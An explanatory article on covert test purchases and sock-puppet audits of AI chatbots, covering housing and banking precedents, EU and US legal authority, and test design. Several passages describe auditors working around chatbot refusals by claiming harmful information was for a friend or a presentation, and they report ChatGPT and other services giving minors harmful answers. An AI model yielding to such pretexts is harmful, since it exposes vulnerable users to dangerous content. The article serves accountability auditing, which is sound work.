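# Mystery shopping and covert test purchases as tools for auditing AI services

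## What covert testing is and how it came to be applied to software

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous chats, but the testers received no alerts for the new accounts. They received alerts only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations.

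This is mystery shopping, which means using a service while posing as an ordinary customer, to record how the seller treats its customers. A test purchase is a purchase made to check a product or service against the law or the seller's claims. It may be open or covert. A covert one needs a cover identity, which is a false or undisclosed identity that conceals the real buyer from the seller. The invented teenagers were cover identities. A regulator's employee who signs up with a private e-mail address and leaves out the employer's name also has one, even without lying. A persona is the set of traits a tester presents to the service, such as age, location and history. The provider is the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A tester might use a covert purchase to check for model substitution, in which the provider serves a customer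 a different model from the one advertised, usually a cheaper one.

In an announced inspection, inspectors identify themselves and their authority, ask for documents and perhaps watch a demonstration. Because the seller knows which customer or query is the inspector's, it can behave better until the inspection ends. For example, a bank can put its best adviser at the desk, and a software company can treat the inspector's account more carefully than other accounts. Keeping the inspection secret removes that opportunity.

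*SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'*, a part of the handbook in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains how it supervises financial firms, notes that it is hard to establish afterwards what a firm said to a real customer. Mystery shopping avoids this problem because the shopper can record the conversation as it happens. The secrecy need not be total, since the FCA may tell firms beforehand which issue it is looking into, as long as they cannot tell which caller is the shopper.

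### Shop staff, bank advisers and landlords

Commercial mystery shopping caught on in the 1940s as a way for companies to check on their own staff, and the procedure has changed little since. A paid shopper visits a branch, buys something or asks for advice, and fills in a questionnaire. The shopper deceives the employee, usually with the employer's consent. Trade bodies advise against dismissing anyone over a bad report, but some employers have done so.

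Regulators also pose as customers, but without the seller's consent, to check whether sellers obey the law. British trading standards officers send child volunteers into shops to try to buy age-restricted goods. Staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, made undercover calls to more than 250 funeral providers during 2023 and found violations on 39 of the calls, most often a refusal to answer questions about prices. The comparable bodies in the European Union are the market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the EU market, now including AI systems, comply with the law.

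Between March and September 2012, shoppers approached six large firms in British retail banking as customers with £30,000 to £40,000 to invest. They had no script, answered questions based on their own finances, recorded every meeting and stopped just short of signing. *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013), a review by the Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority, covers 231 of these visits. Its assessors judged the advice unsuitable in 11% of them. In a further 15%, the adviser had gathered too little information for the assessors to tell whether the advice was suitable.

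The recordings also revealed problems that would not have shown up in the banks' own files. One customer wanted her money back after three years for a holiday, but the adviser's written report said she would invest for at least five. Another adviser entered a 20-year term in the bank's system to get around its limits on risk. The 11% figure, however, depends on the mix of scenarios used. In one visit in ten, the customer needed the money after three to four years, and most of those visits ended in unsuitable advice. By a rough calculation, they produced about half of all the unsuitable recommendations.

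A lone shopper also can't tell whether an agent who showed them two apartments would have shown someone else three. Fair housing groups in the United States have addressed this since the 1960s with paired testing. Two testers who are alike except for one trait make the same request, and researchers compare how the seller treats them.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has used paired tests in national studies about once a decade since the late 1970s. According to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), the fourth study covered 28 metropolitan areas and included 8,047 tests. Of these, 4,838 concerned homes for rent and the other 3,209 homes for sale. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. One white tester and one black, Hispanic or Asian tester asked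 about the same recently advertised unit and separately recorded what happened. The two were matched on age and gender, and both were plainly able to afford the home.

In a housing discrimination study by Turner and colleagues, agents rarely refused minority testers an appointment, but they mentioned fewer homes to some groups. They mentioned 11.4% fewer units to black renters than to equally qualified white renters. Black homebuyers heard about 17.0% fewer homes than white homebuyers, and Asian homebuyers 15.5% fewer, while the difference for Hispanic homebuyers was not statistically significant. In one rental test, the agent showed the white tester two apartments and, two hours later, told the Hispanic tester that nothing was available. Neither tester could have detected the difference from their own visit alone. In HUD's *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Face More Subtle Housing Discrimination*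 (2013), Margery Turner, the study's first author, says these forms of discrimination are very hard for victims to detect.

The figures probably understate the problem, because the testers were better off than the average minority homeseeker and the tests ended before any application for a lease or mortgage. But researchers cannot assign race to a person at random, and testers usually know what the study is about, so their expectations may affect the encounter.

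Human testers can differ in manner and tone of voice, so researchers who study hiring often use written applications instead. They send employers equivalent résumés that differ only in the name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and compare the responses. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) extended this method to tests in which a computer program fills in the form.

### SABRE and the five designs

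American Airlines built the SABRE booking system with IBM and launched it in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights, including those of other airlines. American's employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the list even when it was not the best one. The company began ranking flights by criteria that favoured its own, a practice its staff called "screen science". Agents and competitors eventually noticed that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Robert Crandall, the airline's president, told Congress that this preferential display was why the airline had built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

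American was clumsy enough for its users to catch it. Sandvig and colleagues worried more about cases that no user would notice. A search engine that ranks its owner's health pages first may satisfy the person searching while harming competing sites. A personalised service shows each user something different, so it is hard to infer the overall pattern from one person's experience. Finding the pattern takes many systematic queries or observations, and Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to do this.

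In a code audit, the researcher reads the program, much as the 1984 order allowed for SABRE. This can expose the program's rules, but it seldom shows how they affect a particular user, because that depends on the data they process. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. Companies also guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and full disclosure would help spammers. A large language model is even harder to read because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights rather than written rules.

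A noninvasive user audit collects information about what users already do and see, through a survey or software that saves the pages they view. It does not disturb the platform and is unlikely to breach its terms of service. But because nothing is randomly assigned, a researcher who finds that poorer users get worse results cannot say why. The sample must also include enough people from the groups being studied, and they may misremember what they saw or decline to discuss their health or income.

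The scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries without imitating a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to find 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. It suits public information and large inventories. As with the user survey, causes are hard to establish. The method also cannot show how the platform treats different kinds of customer, because the script does not imitate one.

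A sock-puppet audit is a test in which computer programs pose as users of an online service. Sandvig and colleagues call it "essentially a classic audit study", with programs in place of hired actors. The researcher creates accounts that differ in one trait and compares what the service returns to each. The main attraction is control, because the researcher can randomly assign an account traits, such as race, that can't be assigned to a human tester. These can include traits that people are reluctant to discuss in a survey, such as HIV status or poverty. However, the false accounts deceive the platform, expose the researcher to legal risk, and in sufficient numbers might alter the algorithm under study.

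Hiring a few people instead would remove most of these problems, but Sandvig and colleagues thought a handful of testers could not run enough tests to detect a misbehaving algorithm. The crowdsourced audit uses the sock-puppet design but replaces the programs with large numbers of people, recruited through a marketplace for small paid tasks such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers thought it the most promising of the five designs, largely for legal reasons. Computer-misuse law and terms of service mainly restrict automated access, so a person who is paid to use a website probably violates neither. The researchers admitted that this distinction seems absurd. Some crowdsourced studies can also avoid deception, for instance when people in different countries run the same search from where they really are.

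The main drawback is the expense, so they suggested using volunteers who would act as "secret shoppers" and take on traits that were not their own. The term comes from commerce, where the method began. They acknowledged that this approach would reintroduce false data. People also differ in more ways than the one under study, as any two housing testers do, so using a crowd gives researchers less control than using programs.

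They expected legal trouble to make sock puppets unworkable in many important situations, which now looks too pessimistic for chatbots. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports a sock-puppet audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. Programs ran 1,050 experiments, writing as children of 5, 7, 9 and 11 and, for comparison, as teenagers and adults. Some messages stated an age or school grade, while others only hinted at it through spelling, homework or favourite television shows. When the age was explicit, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93–99% of the time. None of them blocked a simulated child, although all five providers' policies exclude children under 13, except for parent-supervised accounts at Google.

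When the programs gave only hints, the estimates were right far less often, rising from 19% at first to 42% as the hints accumulated. A service that does nothing in those conversations may not have detected the persona. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in housing, where testers whose ethnicity was easier to recognise faced more discrimination.

The sessions were also short, averaging about five minutes, so a provider that waits for days of evidence before acting would look negligent. At least for ChatGPT, though, a longer test had a similar result. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a week in which testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts with teenage content from accounts registered to adults. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teen version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13.

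### From landlords to platforms

The core of the older method carries over to AI services almost unchanged. The seller takes the tester for a customer, the tester's persona varies in one respect, and the tester records the full exchange. Housing and hiring audits take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Researchers have tolerated this only because the evidence matters so much, and they do not tolerate it in every setting. In 2001, a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen of them sued. The objection is weaker for AI services, because an automated query to a large platform takes up only a little of the company's computing time.

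The early housing audits tested many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was across a market, not to investigate any one of them. Online markets are far more concentrated. Sandvig and colleagues note that Google's share of searches reached 98% in some countries, which makes a survey of "all search engines" of little use, and each platform also needs its own testing software. An audit of a platform therefore resembles an investigation of one company. A few misread encounters among 8,047 pairs barely move a national average, but in a test of a single provider they can lead to a public accusation. This makes the false-positive rate, the share of honest services that a test wrongly flags, much more important.

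A company under investigation can also resist by invoking its terms of service, trying to recognise testers and treat them differently, or disputing the findings. After the tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts, OpenAI disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on newly linked accounts. An hour-long test on a new account could therefore fail to trigger an alert that the same conversation would trigger the next day. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after those first few hours.

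## Establishing who may test and on what legal authority

Neither the Youth AI Safety Institute nor Fowler needed permission to open accounts on ChatGPT. But they could not make OpenAI explain what its systems did with those accounts, and OpenAI could have closed them at any time. A public authority can demand an explanation and order a company to correct a breach. However, an official who poses as a customer needs legal authority to do so, which in the EU comes from several laws read together.

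### The power to buy under a cover identity

The chain of legal authority starts with a law about ordinary goods such as toys and machinery. Article 14(4)(j) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) gives market surveillance authorities the power "to acquire product samples, including under a cover identity". They may inspect and reverse-engineer the samples to find breaches and obtain evidence. For example, an inspector can order a toy under an invented name, take it apart in a laboratory and write to the manufacturer only afterwards.

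Article 74 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this power to software. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, "product" in the 2019 regulation includes every AI system within the act's scope, and "economic operator" includes every kind of operator the act covers, including firms that only use an AI system in their business. An authority can therefore raise a bad test result with the bank that runs a chatbot as well as with the company that developed it. Paragraph 5 lets authorities acquire samples remotely, so an inspector can sign up from a desk.

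A free chatbot run from California can also fall under these rules. The 2019 regulation covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, and an online offer counts if the company directs it at people in a member state.

Article 14 obliges member states to give their authorities the power to open false accounts, but does not itself authorise officials to do so. Member states may require an authority to obtain a court's approval first. Authorities must also act proportionately, taking account of the suspected harm. Anyone planning an official test should therefore start with the national law that confers the power.

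### What counts as a sample

The European Parliament and Council did not define "sample", and the word fits online services badly. An authority that buys a phone charger can store it, send it to a second laboratory and let the manufacturer examine the same item. An authority that subscribes to a chatbot has nothing comparable to keep, and the provider can change the model the next day.

When an authority buys access to an AI service, the account is most naturally read as the sample and each conversation as a test of it. On a narrower reading, only the answers are the sample, because nothing else reaches the tester's computer. The authority has to preserve the answers as evidence on either reading, so the distinction matters less than it might seem. If anyone can download the model's weights, the authority can keep a copy and run it again, which largely removes the problem of defining and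 preserving the sample.

Reverse-engineering is also hard to apply to AI services. An outsider cannot examine the internals of a model that runs on the provider's computers, and can only send it queries and infer from the answers how it behaves or which model is replying. The same clause lets authorities inspect a sample, and asking a chatbot questions is the obvious way to inspect one, so a provider would gain little by arguing that querying is not reverse-engineering.

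The power to take samples might not cover a model accessed through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Article 74 covers AI systems, such as a chatbot with its own app, but a bare model behind an API may be only a model. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter and provides separate powers to investigate their providers. The app may also add instructions and filters that the API lacks, so a test of what teenagers see should use the app.

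### Covert purchases and open requests

An authority can also ask openly, and for some systems the AI Act gives it a great deal of access.

| Power | AI systems covered | Does the company know? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a sample under a cover identity, Article 14(4)(j) | All within the AI Act's scope | Not until the authority tells it | Proportionate use |
| Demanding documents and technical data, Article 14(4)(a) | All within the AI Act's scope | Yes | Relevance to compliance |
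| Access to documentation and data sets, Article 74(12) | High-risk only | Yes | Limited to what the authority's tasks require |
| Access to source code, Article 74(13) | High-risk only | Yes | Code necessary, and other checks exhausted or insufficient |

High-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, are subject to stricter rules under the act. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not in this category. An authority that suspects a breach involving such a chatbot can still demand documents, but it has no right to the training data under Article 74(12). Covert purchases are therefore relatively more important for the services that most people use.

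An authority can also learn different things from a provider's records than from test purchases. Training data may help explain why a hiring tool ranks women lower, which purchases could not do. But documents describe the model that a provider says it serves, so an authority that suspects model substitution has to check what paying customers receive.

An authority that plans both covert test purchases and an open request should usually make the purchases first, because the request warns the company. The results may also help the authority obtain source code later. To do that, it must show that checks based on the provider's own data and documents are exhausted or insufficient, and a covert test that contradicts those documents would be a good argument that such checks are insufficient.

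The authority may use its test results as evidence whatever their format, and authorities in other member states may rely on them without further formalities. Before issuing an order, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, and the order must state its exact grounds. The secrecy is therefore temporary, and the tester should expect the provider's engineers to examine the findings. Member states may let authorities reclaim the cost of testing from a company found in breach, which could matter to a small authority paying for a long series of subscriptions.

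### Which authority, and which duties

For the best-known chatbots, the relevant authority is probably the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. This covers ChatGPT, since OpenAI develops the chatbot and the models behind it. National authorities remain responsible for a travel company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. The EU has since amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so an authority should check the current Article 75 for exceptions before it opens an account.

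The power is also useful only for duties that a test can check. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and a tester can often check this in one conversation. The act's ban on manipulative AI, in force since February 2025, is much harder to test because it depends on actual or likely significant harm. Many of the remaining duties concern high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them. In the meantime, a covert test of a hiring tool could reveal discrimination, but a case would have to rest on another law.

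The Commission also plans a European Product Act that would revise the 2019 regulation. The power to buy covertly under Article 74 comes from that regulation, so a change to the wording there would also apply to AI.

### Consumer law and the Polish gap

Many complaints about AI subscriptions have little to do with product safety. For example, a provider may advertise one model and serve another, or make the subscription very hard to cancel. Consumer law suits these cases better, and its test purchase power expressly covers services, so the question about samples does not arise.

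The power to make test purchases is in Article 9 of Regulation 2017/2394, on cooperation between national consumer authorities. EUR-Lex's *Cooperation between national authorities on consumer protection laws* gives the regulation's purpose as protecting consumers against cross-border infringements. A European Parliament summary of the 2016 proposal lists test purchases and mystery shopping among the new minimum powers. The European Commission's *Proposal for improved regulation* mentions using them to detect geographical discrimination and to check after-sales conditions. Both uses apply readily to AI services. An authority could buy the same AI subscription from Lisbon and Munich, compare the prices and models, and then try to cancel.

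In Poland, national law still lags behind Regulation 2017/2394, which has applied since January 2020. Inspectors from UOKiK, the Polish consumer authority, may use a false identity to examine how a seller presents an offer, but they may not complete the contract. Rzeczpospolita's *UOKiK jako tajemniczy klient zdemaskuje nieuczciwych sprzedawców* (2026) reports on a draft law, still in consultation in October 2026, that would let inspectors buy and test the product or service.

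UOKiK argues that the current limit prevents it from gathering evidence about the whole sale. Some customers, especially older ones, sign a contract believing they are only making a reservation. The limit is even worse for AI services, because a Polish inspector can read the subscription page but cannot subscribe to find out which model generates the replies.

The EU rules may soon change. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and a second proposal to repeal and replace Regulation 2017/2394. The Commission now coordinates national consumer authorities but, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), cannot enforce these rules directly. Under the proposals it could investigate large cross-border cases itself. Companies from outside the EU would also have to appoint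 a legal representative there, which would affect most of the leading AI providers.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine in the Commission's own cases at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In national cases, the maximum would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. According to the blog, the Commission wants to turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, not through 27 national versions.

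The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed to any of this. The second proposal would repeal the regulation that now contains the power to make test purchases, so an authority planning tests over several years needs to check whether the final text restates that power and whether the Commission may use it too.

### Temu

The Commission has already relied on covert purchases in a large case, though the case concerned physical goods, not AI. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for failing to properly assess the risk that its customers would encounter illegal products.

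An independent testing organisation carried out mystery shopping on behalf of the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium- to high-severity risks because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

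The infringement lay in Temu's 2024 risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service. The test purchases helped to show that the company had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal items. The Commission did not need to know what share of everything on Temu is illegal. The purchases could not have shown this, because the testers bought only from selected categories, and the Commission's announcement gives no exact percentages.

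The Commission based its case on the purchases together with Temu's risk assessments, Temu's replies to two formal requests for information, material from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. The data showed high rates of non-compliance in the product categories tested. The process took 19 months from the opening of formal proceedings in October 2024, and Temu then had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan to correct the problems.

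An AI case could follow the same pattern. An authority could compare the risk assessments that AI providers publish about their own models with what covert testers experience. The evidence would be harder to reproduce, though, because a chatbot may give a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time, whereas a dangerous charger is still dangerous when Temu's own laboratory tests it.

### Testers without public powers

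A journalist, researcher or charity has no special right to test and uses the service on the provider's terms. These commonly require truthful registration details, so a sock-puppet audit may breach them from its first login. The provider usually does no more than close the accounts. It could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show much loss from a few hundred conversations.

In the United States, researchers worried more about prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. If a website's terms determine who has authorisation, giving a false name on a sign-up form could be a federal crime.

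Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, and several others challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court in 2016. By 2020 the case, now called *Sandvig v. Barr*, had narrowed to a plan by computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites and test for discrimination. Judge John Bates held that violating a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. He reasoned that otherwise companies could define crimes in documents that few users read. Since the plan was lawful, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research.

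A ruling by one district court does not bind the others, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court also read the law narrowly. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. A tester who joins a chatbot service that is open to anyone therefore seems fairly safe. A tester who returns under a new name after a ban seems less safe, and one who uses a forged document to pass an identity check risks prosecution under other laws.

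Testers can sometimes sue over what a test reveals. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester had asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told Coleman that nothing was available and told the white tester that apartments were available. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue even though she had never intended to rent and may well have expected a lie. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and the company had violated hers. The white tester had received accurate answers, so he could not sue on that ground.

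The ruling would fit a landlord's chatbot fairly well if a person asks the questions. If a white researcher instead runs a program with a black persona, the false answer reaches someone who has not personally suffered discrimination, and a court might well find no injury. Outside housing, the tester would first have to find a statute that grants a similar right to information.

The Supreme Court has also become less generous about who has standing to sue. In 2023 it took up the case of a woman who sued hotels because their websites lacked information for disabled guests, although she had no plans to stay there. It dismissed the case as moot. A year later, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, it called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend it.

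Private testers can still pass their findings to an authority. EU law requires market surveillance authorities to take account of consumer complaints and media reports when they choose what to check. The authorities may also organise joint activities with consumer organisations, but they must publish the agreement and the names of the parties. Publication need not ruin a covert test, because companies would learn who is involved but not which accounts the testers are using.

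### Deception and entrapment

Even a lawful test involves a lie or a silence meant to mislead. One can object that companies and their staff have a right to know who they are dealing with, and that officials in particular should not lie to people they only suspect of wrongdoing, let alone people they do not suspect at all.

Arguably, a business open to the public has already agreed to serve strangers without asking about their motives. A US appeals court reasoned along these lines in *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), after a television programme sent people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at eye clinics. Judge Richard Posner compared them with restaurant critics who conceal their identity and testers who pose as home buyers, and the court held that the test patients' deception did not make their visits trespass.

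Another reply comes from UOKiK's argument for the Polish draft law, which is that some practices are visible only to someone the seller believes is a customer. This justifies the deception only where an open request would not work, and only as much of it as the test needs. A regulator can reduce the deception further by announcing tests in advance, as the FCA may do.

Testing a chatbot often involves no person who could be deceived. But if the service passes alarming conversations to human reviewers, a tester posing as a suicidal teenager takes up reviewers' time that a real suicidal teenager may need. The harm is greater if the service contacts the emergency services. Testers who use such personas should find out beforehand where the alerts go and stop before the service sends help.

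A tester may be accused of entrapment, that is, of causing the breach that the test uncovered. In US law, entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge when agents of the state induced a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. A newspaper or charity acting on its own cannot entrap anyone in this sense. European courts apply a similar idea to undercover police. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a drug trial unfair because two officers had instigated the offence by asking a man with no criminal record to get them heroin.

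Ordinary test purchases seldom come close to entrapment. In *Looseley* (2001), Britain's highest court asked whether the police had done more than present an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime. English judges had already upheld a case against a taxi driver who picked up plain-clothes officers in an area where he had no licence. The officers had only hailed him, as any passenger might.

The same standard works for chatbots. A tester who writes as a 13-year-old and asks about skipping meals gives the service an ordinary opportunity to fail. Spending forty messages wearing down a refusal instead tests how well the service resists attack, which is a useful but different finding. EU product law makes a similar distinction, requiring a product to comply when people use it as intended or in ways the company can reasonably foresee. The distinction is not sharp, because some determined misuse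 is also foreseeable when a service has hundreds of millions of users. Testers who report how many attempts the failure took at least let others judge whether the test went beyond foreseeable use.

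## Designing and running the test

Before opening any accounts, a tester has to turn the legal duty or public promise into a question with a clear yes-or-no answer. "Is this chatbot safe for teenagers?" is too vague, because readers of the same transcript will disagree about whether a dangerous answer that comes with a warning is acceptable. OpenAI's promise to notify parents is easier to test. The tester could check whether the linked parent received an alert within 24 hours of a message in which the teenager describes a plan to hurt themselves. The tester should link the accounts a few days earlier, to allow for OpenAI's activation delay.

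To test compliance with the AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, a tester could ask whether the service disclosed this by the end of its first reply. The tester should write down the question, the deadline and how to treat borderline cases before seeing any results, because someone who reads the transcripts first can usually find a definition under which the service failed.

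A narrow question also limits what the answer can show. In 2025 three American groups tested whether the grocery delivery service Instacart charges different people different amounts for the same items at the same store (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart Different Price*, slides, 2026). Two screenshots with different prices are enough to answer yes, but they don't explain the difference.

### The app or the API

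A short program can send thousands of requests overnight through the API to a model that the tester chooses by name. But the API may lack the app's own safeguards, and the app may use a different model.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, ran the same attacks through the API and in the app, pressing for harmful content over several messages. ChatGPT produced it in 62% of the attacks through the API and 38% in the app. Gemini produced it in 62% through the API and 67% in the app, so a tester can't assume that the app is safer. The ChatGPT app mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one, so the researchers could not tell whether the app's safeguards or the change of model explained ChatGPT's lower rate in the app.

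For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used both the ChatGPT app and the API. The report's headline figure comes from the API tests. For the app tests, researchers registered three free accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The researchers had 20 prepared prompts for each persona and up to two hours to work through them. They also followed some of ChatGPT's suggestions, and when it refused a request, they tried saying that the information was for a friend or a presentation. They recorded harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts.

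For the API part, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful, which is the 53% reported in headlines. These requests were not tied to an account, so they included no date of birth, and only one of the 60 prompts states the user's age. The 53% therefore measures how often the model gives harmful answers to anyone who asks, and is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats a registered 13-year-old. The group wrote in its web summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), that it had repeated each test 20 times, but it repeated only the prompts, not the conversations.

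Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer through the API, even once in 20 attempts. Hidden instructions may have made the app more compliant, as the researchers suspected, but the app conversations also included earlier messages and excuses. The API requests had no earlier messages and, with one exception, no excuse.

O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) note in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* that OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was still refining how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations. OpenAI was more specific about a later test in which, by the group's count, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and the older GPT-4o to 52 of 120. According to Futurism, OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API, which lacks some of the app's safeguards, and that the results did not reflect its October updates.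 The group could have weakened the first objection by running a sample of the prompts in the app. The gap between the models was also fairly weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in six if the answers were independent.

### Building the personas

In a paired test, the service must be able to detect the trait that separates the two personas. The simplest way is to state the trait, for instance in the first message or through the date of birth entered at registration. For services that infer traits from a customer's behaviour, the tester has to build a history.

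In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020), Asplund, Eslami and colleagues trained sock puppets by giving each one an online profile associated with a particular race or gender. They verified that each profile had taken on the trait before comparing the housing adverts and property recommendations it received. The number and type of adverts differed by race, and the recommendations differed by gender. Without this check, a finding of no difference could have arisen simply because the profiles looked alike to the sites.

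With a chatbot, the tester can check whether an account has moved to the teen version. The tester can also set up a few spare accounts in the same way and ask the chatbot to guess the user's age. The spare accounts should stay out of the main test, because the question could change how the service behaves afterwards.

Who should play the personas depends largely on the trait being tested. Programs are best when the tester can convey the trait in text, since they send identical words each time and cost little to rerun. Hired people can respond to unexpected turns in a conversation and use apps that block automated access. If the trait is a long purchase history or living in a particular neighbourhood, the tester may need volunteers who already have it, but then can't assign it at random.

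The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises a WIRED investigation published in June 2026. Meta used hundreds of contractors, managed by a company called Covalen, who opened accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI with birth dates that made them under 18. One round, which ended in August 2025, had more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm and at least 239 about sex or romance. In one, the contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

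Meta called this responsible, industry-standard testing and said it did not train its models on competitors' answers. Character.AI said the contractors had violated its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it had not approved the tests. According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, Google could not determine whether they broke its terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, worried that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices.

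The documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the answers, and the number of prompts alone is not enough to work out how often the chatbots failed. Covalen's contractors also used prompts meant to draw out answers that the chatbots should refuse, so the results would be better evidence of how well the chatbots resist pressure than of how they behave in ordinary use.

### What matching leaves out

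Human testers introduce a problem that the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman described in *The Urban Institute Audit Studies* (1993), a critique of paired tests in hiring. Researchers can match two testers on age, education and dress, but employers also respond to traits researchers can't see, such as warmth or confidence. If the white tester in a pair happens to interview better, this will look like discrimination. Sending the same pair to another hundred employers doesn't help, because the difference between them remains. Careful matching can even make the problem worse, since an employer who sees two equal résumés can only choose based on the unmatched traits.

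They also raised a subtler objection, which applies even if the two groups are equally good on average. Suppose an employer sets a high bar and believes that one group varies more than the other. If two applicants have equally mediocre résumés, the one from the more variable group is more likely to clear the bar. If both résumés are excellent, the applicant from the less variable group has the advantage because they are the safer choice. The size and even the direction of the measured gap can therefore depend on the résumé the researchers happened to write.

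Scripted personas largely remove the first problem, because two programs that send the same words at the same speed can't differ in charm. But a name such as Lakisha may suggest income or education as well as race, so the tester should use several names for each group. The second problem remains, because a hiring model may have learned the same beliefs about the two groups from its training data. Testing each pair of names with weak, average and strong résumés would at least show whether the result depends on the applicant's quality.

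Even when testers follow the same script, the accounts behind the personas may also differ in age, device or internet address, and the company may have put them in different groups of its own experiments. The tester can't see those groups, so the best protection is to use many accounts and assign the personas to them at random.

### Order, timing and repetition

The Instacart test shows how much a company's own experiments can matter. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five sessions that the group ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same Safeway or Target store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time. They selected in-store pickup where possible, so that delivery would not affect the price, and took screenshots without buying anything.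 In the fifth, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington. The results were similar, so the shoppers' locations probably did not explain the price differences.

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Because everyone shopped at the same time, Instacart could not attribute the differences to prices changing during the day.

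The researchers also checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart predicted what a shopper paid, and found no statistically meaningful link. With 193 usable submissions across five stores, they could have missed a small one, and they had no shopping histories for the Safeway sessions. Instacart said it assigned customers to price groups at random, without using personal data. The findings are consistent with that, but screenshots can't prove it.

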